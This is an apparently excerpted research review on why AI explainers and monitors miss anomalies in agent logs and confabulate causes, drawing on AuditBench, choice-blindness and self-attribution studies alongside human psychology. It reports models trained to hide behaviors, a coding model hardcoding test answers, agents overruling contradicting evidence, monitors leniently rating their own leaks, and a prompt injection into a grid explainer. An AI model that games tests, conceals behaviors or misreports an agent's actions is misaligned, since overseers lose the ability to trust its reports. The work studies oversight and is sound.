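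Larger models can also have the relevant evidence and draw the wrong conclusion from it. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviors, then trained them not to admit to the behavior. An investigator agent running Claude Haiku 4.5 questioned each version, then made ten guesses about what was wrong, and succeeded if any of them was right. The researchers ran the agent 16 times on each version with each set of tools.

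The agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs with only an ordinary chat. The best tool, which used a second model to generate many varied prompts, raised this to 58%. Several other tools turned up relevant evidence without improving the agent's results, which Sheshadri and colleagues call the tool-to-agent gap. One such tool supplied summaries of test conversations run by Petri, an automated auditor. Agents with access to those summaries succeeded in 30.9% of runs, slightly less often than agents without them.

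One of the hidden behaviors was to become drastically more peppy as a conversation went on. The summaries described the escalating enthusiasm directly, but the agents who read them diagnosed sycophancy, the tendency to flatter users or tell them what they want to hear. The escalation was the clue they missed, since a sycophantic model can be just as flattering in its first reply as in its twentieth.

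The agents were looking for faults, and sycophancy is a fault, so this was not normalizing. But it shows how an explainer could fit an unfamiliar detail into a familiar category and send its overseer to investigate the wrong problem. Something similar happened with a model that cheated on impossible programming problems by hardcoding the answers to the tests. A tool that reads the model's activations pointed to the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, and the agents responded with general questions about puzzles and code.

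Sheshadri and colleagues explain these cases by saying that checking evidence against a hypothesis is easier than coming up with the right one. Their method for comparing tools relies on this. They told a model what the hidden behavior was and asked whether each piece of a tool's output pointed to it, so that the tool's score would not depend on anyone's ability to guess the behavior.

The gap is not universal. The agent identified one version's skepticism of AI regulation in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone and in 8 of 16 with the activation-reading tool. Evidence also misled agents in the other direction. When the researchers steered models toward honesty, the models often falsely confessed to misbehavior, and the agents followed these false leads.

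A newer study with stronger models found the same gap in a setting where the researchers could check every step. In *Treating the Symptom, Missing the Cause*, Gogleva, Charman and colleagues (2026) built simulated organisms with 20 genes, three external signals and three measurable traits. Each organism had one hidden fault, such as a gene stuck at high activity. An agent could run up to 31 experiments, mostly raising or lowering gene activity. It then had to name the fault before it could try to restore the organism to health.

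Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 each restored all 20 organisms of medium difficulty, but Opus correctly diagnosed only 55% of them and Sonnet 35%. An agent can often compensate for a fault by adjusting a different gene, much as a coding agent can make tests pass without fixing the bug.

The researchers had built the organisms, so they could work out which experiments would separate the true fault from a rival explanation for the same symptoms. In 91% of the sessions where such experiments existed, the agent ran at least one before committing to a diagnosis, but only 30% of those diagnoses were correct. The evidence was usually plain to see, almost always including a result from changing a single gene or signal, and it came early enough for agents to typically run 16 more experiments after first seeing it.

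Every gene and trait had an invented name, so prior knowledge cannot explain these errors, though it might explain those in Zhang and Li's study of altered datasets. A model can therefore misinterpret decisive evidence for reasons other than belief bias.

### Noticing a contradiction and overruling it

Sometimes an agent gets further than Qwen did and says that the evidence contradicts its answer, but keeps the answer anyway. *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent running Claude Sonnet 4.5 that was identifying an unknown molecule. The agent proposed an isopropyl ester and simulated its spectrum. The simulation had a signal from six hydrogen atoms where the measured spectrum had one from only three. "So this isn't isopropyl ester," the agent wrote. A few messages later, it said that simulations can have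 errors and submitted the isopropyl ester as its final answer.

In Chinn and Brewer's terms, the agent rejected the data. It had a reason, since simulated spectra are imperfect, but it did not check whether this simulation was wrong.

Ríos-García and colleagues looked for this pattern in a sample of the more than 25,000 runs they collected across eight scientific fields. The agent left a contradiction unresolved, neither revising its hypothesis nor proposing another, in 23% of the records from Claude Sonnet 4.5, 24% of those from GPT-4o and 8% of those from GPT-OSS-120B. Their headline figure, 68%, is the share of records in which the agent gathered some evidence and never used it.

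The larger figure is weaker evidence about anomalies. Most unused evidence is presumably unremarkable, and a long investigation has more chances to leave something unused. Sonnet 4.5 left evidence unused in 81% of its records and GPT-OSS-120B in 35%, yet Sonnet revised its conclusion after a refutation about three times as often. The method may also inflate the count. A language model labeled the records a few messages at a time and was told to omit any link between evidence and conclusion that it was unsure of. Evidence without a link counted as unused. Human experts agreed with 95.7% of the labels, but checking the links the model drew won't reveal many of the links it missed.

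In *InquiTree*, Cui (2026) planted anomalies in the results that agents received. The agents worked through research questions from 30 neuroscience papers by proposing studies, and some of the results they got back were plausible fakes that contradicted the paper the question came from. After each result, an agent could redo the study, explore a new topic or draw a conclusion. Cui counted a fake as spotted if the agent immediately asked to redo the study.

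When Cui showed models each fake result on its own and asked whether it was scientifically valid, many of them judged correctly about half the time. During an investigation, agents sometimes challenged fewer than half of the fakes. Cui calls this "cognitive tunneling" and suggests that keeping track of a long investigation leaves agents less capacity for skepticism.

We can't tell from these figures whether skepticism fades as context grows, because Cui compared isolated results with results inside an investigation and did not vary the investigation's length. The two measures also differ. One is an answer to a direct question, and the other is whether the agent used a turn to repeat a study, so an agent that wrote down a doubt and moved on would count as having missed the fake.

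Cui also reports that agents hardly ever asked to redo a study whose result was genuine. Suppose an agent challenges 30% of fake results and 2% of genuine ones. It tells the two apart better than a model that rejects half of all results, even though it catches fewer fakes. Psychologists who study how people detect faint signals distinguish sensitivity, which is how well someone can tell a signal from noise, from the criterion, which is how much evidence they require before reporting a signal. Cui's agents may have missed fake results more because their criterion was demanding than because their sensitivity was low.

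Either way, the agent did not report the fakes. If such an agent flagged about 30% of fakes, as in this illustration, an overseer relying on it would not hear about most of them. Readers of its conclusions also couldn't tell whether it had missed the other fakes or had noticed them and called them normal.

### Unable to tell, or able and not telling

Gogleva and colleagues tried to find the step at which their agents failed. They cut the records of 43 real investigations off just before the diagnosis and gave them to seven models with different amounts of help. They also tested the models on single results taken out of context.

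| What the model received | Correct answers, range across seven models |
|---|---|
| One decisive result, two possible faults, and what each fault predicts | 97–100% |
| The full record, two possible faults, and what each predicts for every experiment | 88–100% |
| The full record and two possible faults | 51–74% |
| The full record only | 37–77% |
| Its own live investigation of the same organisms | 9–58% |

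The models could interpret a decisive result and find it in a record of about 22 experiments. Most of them also gave up an assigned hypothesis when a result contradicted it. Their accuracy dropped when they had to work out for themselves what each fault would do to the organism. At this step, the weakest models scored barely above the 50% expected from guessing between two options.

Gogleva and colleagues conclude that the models cannot reliably derive these predictions. If they are right, a model can accurately describe what a system did and still fail to flag an anomaly, because recognizing a result as surprising requires comparing it with a prediction of what a healthy system would do.

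One result is hard to explain by a simple lack of ability, which would make naming a fault harder than choosing between two. Qwen 3.5 chose correctly between two faults 53% of the time, but it was right 77% of the time when it had to name the fault outright, with roughly 40 possibilities. The models also had to answer within about 1,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word), which left little room to work through 22 experiments under two hypotheses. With more space, some might have derived the predictions they missed.

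The cases also differ greatly in how much ability they require. A model has to simulate a network of 20 genes to predict how a change spreads through it, but it needs only the word "invalid" to see that an invalid checksum is abnormal. Qwen3 8B had written down the discrepancy, and a model of the same size flagged it, so inability is a poor explanation of Qwen's replies, although Mao did not test this possibility directly. The agent with the isopropyl ester clearly had the ability, since it stated the correct inference before overruling it. The investigator agents in *AuditBench* are somewhere in between, because they had to come up with their own hypothesis.

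The invented example is fairly easy. An explainer can see that the last test run was too fast just by comparing it with the first, but a request to "describe what the agent did" gives it no particular reason to make that comparison.

### Asking what was unexpected

If many explainers can recognize an anomaly but don't do so when they write a description, they should flag more anomalies when asked about them directly. To test this, researchers could give two groups of explainers the same logs, each with a planted anomaly. They would ask one group to describe what happened, and the other to list anything they wouldn't expect from a working system and state what they had expected instead.

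Asking for the expectation makes the explainer write down what it expected as well as what happened. An explainer that has written "The tests ran in 0.01 seconds; I would have expected about 40, as in the first run" would find it hard to then call the result "as expected". The overseer can also check the stated expectation. Gogleva and colleagues' models did nearly as well on a full record as on a single result once they had the predictions, and asking for the expectation would make explainers supply their own.

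The direct question should help more when it is easier to work out what to expect. It should help a lot with a run time that an earlier line in the log contradicts, and only a little with a fault that only a simulation would reveal. If it helped equally with both, the explanation given here would be wrong.

The researchers would also need logs with no anomaly in them, because asking about deviations can prompt an explainer to report some that aren't there. Gogleva and colleagues gave their models 43 results that could not separate the two faults, and the models correctly said so only 30% to 53% of the time. Otherwise, they usually picked whichever prediction was numerically closer. Suppose the open request flags 20 of 100 planted anomalies and 1 of 100 clean logs. If the direct question flags 70 and 5, it has recovered anomalies that the open request missed. If it flags 70 and 51, it has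 mostly made the explainer flag more logs, whether or not they contain an anomaly. An overseer with fifty reports to read will soon ignore those flags.

There is already some evidence against the prediction. Cui's instructions invited agents to redo a study if its results "deviate from your expectations", and the agents still accepted fake results. But redoing the study was one of three options, and the other two let the agent continue its work. An explainer whose only task is to list deviations has no such alternative, so it should do better than Cui's agents. If it doesn't, the wording of the request is probably not why anomalies go unreported.

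## Inventing a cause when asked to explain

When an overseer asks why an agent edited a test file, the log may not contain the cause. The explainer can say so, or it can give a cause that sounds right. People often do the second when they explain their own behavior, and two famous cases show how.

### The shovel and the stockings

The first case comes from patients with severe epilepsy whose surgeons had cut the corpus callosum, the largest bundle of nerve fibers between the two halves of the brain. The left hemisphere processes the right side of the visual field and controls the right hand, while the right hemisphere handles the left side and left hand (Gazzaniga, 1998). Since the left hemisphere usually controls speech, researchers could show a picture to the right hemisphere and then ask the left about it.

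In an experiment described in *Divergent hemispheric reasoning strategies*, a patient's left hemisphere saw a chicken claw and his right hemisphere saw a snow scene. He then picked matching cards, pointing to a chicken with his right hand and a shovel with his left. His left hemisphere, which controlled speech, had not seen the snow, so it could not know why the left hand had picked a shovel. When the experimenter asked, the patient said it was simple. He had picked the chicken to match the claw, and the shovel because chicken sheds need cleaning. As *Indeterminacy tolerance as a basis of hemispheric asymmetry within prefrontal cortex* points out, he could have said "I don't know". Instead, he made up a plausible story from background knowledge, which made an anomalous choice seem ordinary.

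The separation between the hemispheres is less complete than this account suggests. *Visual integration across fixation* cites growing evidence that split-brain patients can detect and locate objects anywhere in view and report them in words. But detecting something is easier than knowing what it is. *Split-Brain*, a review, describes a patient called Joe whose left hand drew a cowboy hat after his right hemisphere saw the word "Texas". His spoken comments showed no insight into why he had drawn it.

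*Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) reports a second case, which involved no surgery. The researchers laid out four identical pairs of nylon stockings in a store and asked 52 passersby which was the best quality. People chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left. When asked for their reasons, nobody mentioned position. When asked directly about position, almost everyone denied that it had mattered.

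Nisbett and Wilson admit that some people may have denied the effect of position to avoid looking silly. They also don't know why position mattered, and *Right-side Bias in Choosing an Item from Identical Objects* lists several later studies in which people favored the middle item instead. But the stockings were identical, so nobody's choice could have been caused by a difference in quality.

### Explaining from the outside

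Another experiment in the same paper is closer to an explainer's situation. Women read a long job application in which the researchers had varied five facts, such as whether the applicant had spilled coffee on the interviewer's desk. They judged how intelligent, likable, sympathetic and flexible she was, then said how much each fact had influenced each judgment. A second group, who never saw the application, guessed how facts like these would affect someone's judgment.

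For intelligence, the readers' reports matched the true effects almost perfectly, with a correlation of 0.94, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none. For the other three judgments, the correlations ranged from −0.31 to 0.14. The outsiders gave answers very similar to the readers' and were about as accurate on every judgment. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that both groups relied on common beliefs about what causes what, which happened to be right about intelligence but wrong about the other judgments.

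An explainer that relied on common beliefs about agents would likewise tend to be right about ordinary sessions and wrong about unusual ones, perhaps in equally confident wording. An overseer could check for this by giving a second model the agent's task and final action, without the log, and asking it to explain the action. If the two explanations matched, the log may have contributed nothing to the first.

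The patient and the shoppers were explaining themselves, whereas an explainer describes another system. The explainer has no gap in memory to fill, and it has a log that anyone can compare with its account. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) argues that the stockings study does not discredit introspection, because the study asked about the causes of a decision and not about the process of deciding. This dispute matters less here, because an explainer cannot introspect on either the causes or the process of another system's decisions.

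The patient and the shoppers resemble AI explainers in their willingness to answer. The patient lacked the information he needed, like an explainer whose log records no motive. The shoppers could see the arrangement but left it out of their explanations, much as an explainer might credit a repair despite having a 0.01-second run time in its log.

### What asking "why" does to exceptions

Everyone in both cases was asked to explain, so neither case shows that being asked led them to invent a cause. *The Hazards of Explanation* (Williams, Lombrozo and Rehder, 2013) compared people who had to explain with people who did not.

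In their first experiment, 240 people learned to sort ten vehicles into two made-up categories, Dax and Kez. Each vehicle was a short list of features. One feature was a clue to climate, since Daxes suited cold places and Kezes suited warm ones. Each vehicle also had its own color, so anyone who memorized the ten colors could sort them perfectly.

The climate rule always worked for half the participants. For the rest, the researchers swapped the climate clues of one Dax and one Kez in every round, so two of the ten vehicles broke the rule. After each guess, participants saw the right answer. One group then had to explain aloud why the vehicle might belong to its category, while the other said aloud whatever they were thinking.

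When the rule had exceptions, 52% of the people who explained never sorted all ten vehicles correctly within the 15 rounds allowed, compared with 25% of those who thought aloud. Explaining helped people learn the climate clues but made them worse at remembering the colors, which were the only reliable guide to the exceptions.

In the second experiment, 164 people tried to learn which of ten individuals often gave to charity. Explaining again led to more errors when the patterns had exceptions, and made no significant difference when they had none. People who explained got more of the exceptions wrong than the control group, and the difference lasted through the final round. The evidence that explaining increased errors more on exceptions than on typical cases was borderline (p = 0.054).

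Williams and colleagues think this happens because a satisfying explanation presents a fact as an instance of a broad pattern. So people who are asked "why" look for patterns, even though the instructions didn't mention any. They add that ignoring exceptions can be useful when data are noisy and the pattern is real.

This is the closest evidence from humans that a request to explain can itself hide anomalies. An explainer asked why an agent edited a file might similarly look for a familiar pattern, such as agents fixing configuration errors, and neglect the detail that doesn't fit. But the experiments measured what people learned, whereas an explainer's job is to report. Recordings of the participants' explanations might have shown whether they explained away the exceptions, but a computer error destroyed nearly all the recordings.

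### An explainer for an energy grid

Raval, Shenoy and Vaidheeswaran (2026), in *Triggers and Diagnostics for LLM-Based Interpretability Failures in Active Inference Agents*, tested explainers by having them explain an agent that tracked electricity demand in Germany and raised or lowered generation. The agent updated an explicit estimate of demand every hour by weighing the new reading against what it had expected, so the researchers could measure exactly how far a false reading had shifted the estimate.

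Every hour, an explainer received the agent's previous estimate, the new reading, the updated estimate, the next hour's forecast and the chosen action. The researchers instructed it to act as an expert grid analyst and explain in one sentence why the agent chose that action, focusing on "the practical grid implications, not the math". They used GPT-4o, Claude 3 Opus and a version of Gemini. The first two date from 2024 and are far behind current models.

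**False readings.** The researchers added 600 megawatts (MW) to each of ten consecutive hourly readings. The addition was about one and a half times the agent's usual error of 403 MW, and it threw off the agent's estimate by up to 490 MW, or 0.9% of the grid's capacity. None of the 30 explanations flagged a reading, which required naming a discrepancy with the earlier trend, calling the reading suspect, or recommending a check. In the tenth hour, GPT-4o wrote that the agent had raised generation in "a routine response" to rising demand. The reading was 52,780 MW, but true demand was 52,180 MW, which was below the forecast.

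The explainers may not have been able to do better. They saw one hour at a time, and by the tenth hour the agent's previous estimate already included much of the error, so the new reading would have looked less odd beside it. Ten errors in the same direction might have revealed the problem, but no explainer saw all ten. Raval and colleagues also acknowledge that 490 MW may be too small for any sensible detector to catch. They describe this test as free of bias from the prompt's wording, but elsewhere they say that the phrase "not the math" discourages checking numbers.

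The researchers then chose 20 cases per explainer in which the agent had raised generation before demand fell, or cut it before demand rose, even though its own planner had a better option. They told the explainer that the agent had chosen the action deliberately. GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus each justified 16 of the 20 actions, and Gemini justified 19. With so few cases, the difference could easily be chance.

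In one answer, Claude invented a cause for an agent's decision to cut generation. The reading was 49,840 MW, and the forecast was higher, at 50,210 MW. Claude wrote that the agent was "anticipating a softer next-hour load relative to current generation". The prompt gave no figure for current generation, so Claude had no basis for suggesting that there was too much of it. Claude should at least have questioned the cut, because the prompt included the rising forecast.

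Other cases may have been less clear. Whether an action was wrong depended on the next hour's actual demand and on how the agent ranked its options, and the explainer was given neither. Raval and colleagues also wrote down their exact definition of a wrong action after running the experiment, and they have no adequate record of how they picked the 20 cases. The 80–95% rate is therefore weak evidence of how often explainers would justify bad actions elsewhere.

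**Injected text.** Finally, the researchers put instructions into a text label attached to each reading, as an attacker might. All three explainers revealed information from earlier in their prompts, and other attacks worked on only some of them. The paper's table and chart disagree about several of these results. This failure has little to do with confabulation, because the explainer is following someone else's instructions.

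Raval and colleagues propose several ways to find out what went wrong. They would repeat the false-reading test with errors from 0.1% to 25% of capacity, to see whether explainers start to flag the larger ones. They would also run a simple statistical alarm on the same readings. If the alarm caught an error that the explainers missed, that would show the error was large enough to detect.

Their suggested repairs, none of which they tested, include giving the explainer several past hours or a second source of demand data, asking it to flag readings that don't fit, and making it compare the chosen action with the next-best one. They would test the comparison first, on all three failures. If it reduced all three, the failures would probably share a cause, which is that the explainer is prompted for a story but not for an evaluation.

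They also did not test any human operators. They assume that a fluent but wrong account would mislead readers, but acknowledge that they have not shown this. A test with even ten people trying to pick out the corrupted accounts would help settle the question.

### Explaining a bad day from sensor data

Raval and colleagues used only one wording for their request, so they couldn't tell how much of the problem came from the wording. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues compared two wordings in *Causal Stories from Sensor Traces* (2026). They used phone-sensor data and mood reports from three studies of US college students to pick out 829 days on which a student's activity, sleep or mood was unusually low for that student. Three small models explained each day under both wordings and with three different amounts of data, producing 14,922 explanations.

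The open request was to explain what may have caused the unusual day. The bounded request added instructions to use only the listed evidence, acknowledge missing data, separate observation from inference and express uncertainty. Claude Sonnet 4.6 then checked each explanation for 16 kinds of overreach, such as naming an unsupported cause or diagnosing a condition. The score is the share of checks that found overreach.

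| Average overreach score, open → bounded | StudentLife | GLOBEM | CollegeExperience |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.121 → 0.066 | 0.054 → 0.042 | 0.090 → 0.060 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.170 → 0.148 | 0.155 → 0.127 | 0.137 → 0.128 |
| GPT-5 nano | 0.214 → 0.080 | 0.207 → 0.080 | 0.200 → 0.082 |
| All three models | 0.168 → 0.098 | 0.139 → 0.083 | 0.142 → 0.090 |

Overall, the bounded request reduced the average number of faults per explanation from 2.2–2.7 to 1.3–1.6. The effect might have been larger against a truly open request, because in the paper's examples the open version also included mild reminders to separate observations from interpretations.

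The models' most common fault was to describe the day correctly and then add a cause, such as stress or fatigue, that the data did not establish. In one bounded case, Llama wrote that it could not determine the reason for a student's low activity, then suggested reasons anyway. The models rarely got the order of events wrong.

More data did not reliably help. In StudentLife, the average score for open requests was 0.170 with the least data and 0.168 with the most. Zhu and colleagues suggest that details such as class deadlines give a model more material for a plausible story without showing what happened.

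In one of Zhu and colleagues' examples, the data gave a student 25.67 hours of sleep for one day and labeled this as poor sleep. Nobody can sleep that long in a day, so the number needed explaining first, but the request didn't mention the problem. According to their summary, GPT-5 nano called the value unusual for that student and moved on to possible causes.

The scores are rough. Two of the researchers independently scored 100 explanations, and their scores differed by 0.091 on average, which is more than the bounded request's overall benefit in any of the three datasets. Such differences should mostly average out over thousands of explanations, so the benefit is probably real. However, the researchers report how well they agreed with each other but not how well they agreed with Claude.

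The study is also evidence about invented causes in general, not specifically about normalizing. The request had already told the models that the day was unusual, and some of the causes they invented were alarming. Blaming burnout without evidence, for example, is overreaching, but it doesn't make the anomaly seem normal.

### Guesses and findings

A good objection to counting all of this as failure is that a guess can be useful before there is any evidence for it, because it gives people something to check. If someone asks what may have caused a bad day, "perhaps stress" is a reasonable answer, but Zhu and colleagues would count it as overreach if nothing in the data pointed to stress, even if the model hedged carefully.

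Abduction is reasoning from an effect to a possible cause, as when someone sees a wet lawn and supposes that it rained. In *What Kind of Reasoning (if any) is an LLM actually doing?*, Floridi, Morley and colleagues (2025) use "over-abduction" for a model's tendency to offer an explanation where a person might say that more information is needed. They also think models can help scientists who have an odd result by suggesting explanations the scientists had not considered, provided that people then test them.

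Floridi and colleagues leave the testing to people because they think models cannot verify explanations themselves. That claim is too broad for current models with tools, which could open the edited file or rerun the tests. Models also do not always give an answer. When Zhang and Li let their agents report that the data were insufficient, the agents did so in over half the runs where the key evidence was missing.

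Offering hypotheses is part of an explainer's job, but it shouldn't state a guess as a finding, as in "The agent fixed the test configuration." A better report would be: "The agent may have been correcting the file, or it may have changed it so that failing tests would pass. The log doesn't show which, but comparing the old and new versions should."

Adding "may" to the first version would hedge it properly but would not be enough. "The agent may have been fixing the test configuration" still mentions only the harmless possibility, so a busy overseer could easily read it as reassurance. The longer report is useful because it includes the other possibility and a way to decide between them.

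### Open questions on thin evidence

If the request to explain encourages invention, an open "why" question should lead to the most invented causes when the log doesn't contain the answer. Researchers could test this with three versions of a log in which an agent edits a test file. In the first, an engineer asks for the edit and gives the reason. The second contains no reason. The third also contains no reason but includes details that might suggest one, such as an old complaint about the configuration.

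They would ask some explainers, "Why did the agent edit the test file?" They would ask others, "Does the log show why the agent edited the test file? If not, say so." With the first log, both groups should give the engineer's reason. With the other two, explainers asked the first question should more often state a cause as fact. Zhu and colleagues' results suggest that this could happen at least as often with the third log as with the second, even though the third contains more information.

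The prediction could fail for some models. Qwen's score on one sensor dataset fell only from 0.137 to 0.128 under the bounded request, so a different question might barely change its answers. The second question could also make explainers so cautious that they say the reason is missing even from the first log.

The researchers should count invented harmless causes separately from invented harmful ones. An explainer that wrongly accuses the agent of cheating has also invented a cause, but the overseer will probably open the file. If most of the invented causes were accusations, open questions would waste overseers' time more than they would hide anomalies.

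## Defending a choice that was never made

Unlike the split-brain patient and the shoppers, people in a choice-blindness experiment give reasons for a choice they did not make, because the experimenter has secretly switched the item they chose. Researchers can be certain that some of these reasons are invented, because a reason that fits only the switched item cannot have caused the original choice. An explainer could be in a similar position if a log recorded the wrong decision and an overseer asked why the agent had made it.

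### The switched photograph

Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005), in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, used a card trick. The experimenter held up photographs of two women, each with a copy of the other hidden behind it. The participant pointed to the face they found more attractive. The experimenter laid the pictures face down and slid the card hidden behind the chosen picture across the table, covering the chosen picture with his sleeve. The participant picked up the card, which showed the face they had rejected, and explained why they had chosen it.

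Each of 120 people chose one face from each of 15 pairs, and the experimenter switched three of their choices. They noticed 46 of 354 switches (13%) at the time. The figure was at most 26% when it included switches they said afterwards they had noticed. People with unlimited time to choose caught more switches than those with two or five seconds, but the similarity of the two faces made no difference.

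People's reasons for switched choices were as emotional, specific and confident as their reasons for real ones. Some fit only the photograph they were now holding, as when a person who had picked a blond woman said they chose the woman in the new photograph for her dark hair. Others fit only the original choice, such as praise for a woman's smile when the woman in the new photograph looked solemn. Many were general enough to fit either face.

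How often people detect a switch varies with the materials. In *Sad Facial Expressions Increase Choice Blindness*, 60 people detected 34% of switches between neutral faces and 18% of switches between sad ones, including those they reported later.

Someone who doesn't report a switch may also still have noticed it. In *Restoring sight in choice blindness*, Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues (2025) ran two computer versions of the experiment with 64 people and measured their pupils, which widen with surprise. Pupils widened after switches whether or not people reported them. Grassi and colleagues conclude that people often notice but hesitate to speak up. But a widened pupil doesn't show what a person understood, and some comparisons involved as few as 11 people.

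### Switching preferences between chatbot answers

Developers often train language models on the preferences of people who compare two answers and pick the better one. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, tested whether people doing this task would object if their choice was switched. Each of 50 people judged 20 pairs of answers. After four of these choices, Wu showed them the answer they had rejected, presented it as their selection and asked them to justify it. The answer they had chosen was no longer on the screen. People did not object to 182 of the 200 switches, or 91%.

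In one case, a participant chose an answer that linked Lucifer's name "morning star" to the planet Venus. The page then showed the other answer, which wrongly said that Lucifer was a planet. The participant praised its information as "specific and accurate".

But people actively defended the switched answer in fewer than 91% of cases. Only 42 of the 200 justifications (21%) clearly drew on it. Another 69 (34.5%) described the answer the person had chosen, and 71 (35.5%) were too vague to match to either, such as "Good response. I like it". Language models did most of this sorting, so the exact shares are uncertain.

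The 69 justifications suggest that people often kept some memory of their real choice, even when they didn't object. An explainer has no such memory of an agent's decision, so it can detect a false log entry only by comparing it with something else the explainer can see.

### Telling a model that it chose the other answer

Wu then tested fifteen language models on 200 pairs of answers. Each model chose an answer and gave its reasons, which stayed in the conversation. In the main test, the next message calmly misstated the model's choice ("Great, so you preferred Response A") and asked it to elaborate. In another version, the model's first reply contained only the letter of its choice. In a third version, the message stated the choice correctly but said that the other answer was much better and that the model should reconsider.

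| What the model faced | How often it accepted |
|---|---|
| A false statement of its choice, with its reasons in view | At most 1.5% in nine models; 4.1% to 33.0% in the other six |
| A false statement of its choice, with only the letter in view | Significantly more often in four of fifteen models; near-perfect detection in six |
| A correct statement of its choice, with pressure to change it | Median of 91.4% across thirteen models |

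The last row leaves out two models because a coding error had combined the pressure with a false statement.

In a pilot, DeepSeek-V3 caught 99 of 100 false statements. In the case it missed, it had chosen Response B and called Response A "unhelpful and repetitive". When told that it had preferred A, it accepted the claim and explained that A was stronger because it directly addressed the user's request.

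Removing the reasons had the largest effect on DeepSeek-R1, whose rate of accepting the false statement rose from 1.5% to 51.7%. Most of the models showed no significant increase, and one became less likely to accept the statement. DeepSeek-R1 accepted it about half the time even though the conversation still showed its original choice, recorded as a single letter, which contradicted the statement.

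Wu concludes that some models catch false statements by matching them against their earlier text rather than by monitoring themselves. That is a weakness in a study of self-knowledge, but an explainer's job is to compare claims with a record. Some models needed a detailed record to do this well, so a log that includes an agent's reasons may protect against a false entry better than one that lists only its decisions. Models also accepted false statements more readily when their original preference was weak, so ambiguous decisions may be the easiest to misreport.

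The result under pressure differs because the message correctly told the models what they had chosen, and they still gave it up. Changing a close judgment because a user disagrees is not always a mistake. But an overseer who writes "I think the agent was just fixing the configuration" might influence an explainer more than a false log entry would. This is an inference, since Wu's test involved preferences between answers, not factual accounts of a log.

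### Words the model did not write

In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) asked Claude models to say what word came to mind as they read a sentence. Lindsey then wrote the reply for them, using an unrelated word such as "bread", and asked the models whether they had meant to say it. Claude Opus 4.1 typically said it was an accident.

Lindsey next used the steering method described earlier to add a direction representing "bread" to the model's activations as it read the sentence. The model became more likely to say that it had meant the word, and it invented a reason why bread had come to mind. In one example, it then called its own reason bizarre and stopped defending it.

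Lindsey tested whether the effect depended on the matching concept by comparing it with the effect of adding an unrelated one, across 50 pairs of sentences and words. Adding the matching concept after the reply did not have a similar effect, so the model seems to have checked the word against an internal trace of what it had been about to say. The effect was strongest in Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 and appeared only in certain layers. Lindsey describes introspection in these models as highly unreliable.

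An explainer that reads only a log has no such trace of the agent's plans, so a false entry can mislead it without anyone altering its activations.

Detecting interference is also easier than identifying it. *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (Lederman and Mahowald, 2026) repeated another of Lindsey's tests on large open models. The models had to detect an added concept and name it. They could often tell that something was unusual without knowing what it was, and they made up common, concrete answers such as "apple".

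In *Sleight of Word Benchmark*, Cetoli (2026) tested 19 open models by replacing each "the" with an unrelated word or phrase as soon as the model wrote it. The model then had to continue from the altered text. Depending on the model, between 1% and 46% of replies contained a remark that a word was out of place. Fewer than one in 1,000 contained a remark that a word had been substituted.

The models that commented usually offered an innocent cause, such as a typo, a joke or a mistake in the user's question. When the program inserted "Rowboat" into an answer about the days of the week, Qwen2.5-72B noticed the word and apologized for it, but wrongly explained it as its own slip, saying that it had meant to write "That's all!"

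A typo is a sensible guess, since the models had not been told that someone might be changing their words. The test was also very disruptive, making between 62% and 97% of replies incoherent, repetitive or fixated on the odd word. Cetoli found that all 19 models became less certain of their next words after a substitution, and takes this as a sign that they registered it internally. But strange text makes the next word harder to predict in any case, so this need not mean that the models recognized an error.

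### Reasons that follow the record

If a model can explain a word it did not choose, its reasons must come from something other than the choice. Shkolnikov (2026), in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, looked for their source with a guessing game. Two open models were shown ten numbered options and told to choose one secretly and reply only "DONE".

After that reply, every run contained the same text, so the model was in the same state each time and could not have been holding a secret 3 in one run and a secret 7 in another. When Shkolnikov later asked for the number, the answers were spread across all ten options. The models were choosing the number when they answered, although Shkolnikov asked as if they had already chosen it.

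Shkolnikov then let a model pick an option and left that choice in the conversation. The model's later answers favored the same option in about 99% of cases, and its explanations supported whichever option it had picked. In a control where the text supplied a secret choice and a reason for it at the start, the models gave that reason.

A model can therefore report a reason from the record or, when the record contains only the choice, produce a reason to fit it. An overseer who sees only the explanation may not be able to tell which happened. If explainers work the same way, changing the recorded choice would change the reasons they give, even if the agent's real decision stayed the same.

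### When the choice belongs to someone else

An explainer has no choice of its own to defend, unlike the people and models in most of these experiments. Two lines of research suggest that this makes it more impartial.

Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism*, studied choice-supportive bias, the tendency to favor an option because one already chose it. They asked Gemma 3 12B, a small open model, which of two latitudes was correct for a city. They then gave it advice, supposedly from another model, and let it change its answer. Gemma changed its answer 13.1% of the time when it could see its first answer, and 32.5% when it could not.

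Gemma usually abandoned a wrong answer presented as its own when the task was easier, so it was not simply copying what it saw. It had to say which of two numbers was even, which it could do perfectly, and the researchers sometimes showed it the wrong answer as its own. It abandoned that answer 74.5% of the time, compared with 8.8% for an answer it had really given. It still kept the wrong answer about a quarter of the time, although in some of those cases the adviser had endorsed it.

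When the researchers returned to harder questions and told Gemma that the first answer came from a different model, the bias disappeared. Gemma changed the answer 33.2% of the time when the answer was visible and 31.3% when it was hidden, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

Monitors show a related problem called self-attribution bias, in which a model judges an action more leniently when the action appears to be its own. In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) tested ten models on code and computer-use tasks. They placed the same action either in the model's own turn, as though the model had just taken it, or in a user's message in a new conversation.

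The models generally rated an action as safer or more correct when it appeared in their own part of the conversation. In one test, they were five times as likely to approve code that followed a malicious instruction planted in the files if the code appeared to be their own. In another, Claude Opus 4 sometimes gave a leak of confidential documents a risk score of 9 or 10 out of 10 in a fresh conversation and 0 when the leak appeared to be its own. Letting a model reason more did not consistently reduce this bias.

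The bias also made ratings less useful for separating good code from bad. In a fresh conversation, a working patch outscored a broken one about 99% of the time. When models rated patches in the same conversation where they had just written them, the figure fell to between 89% and 92%.

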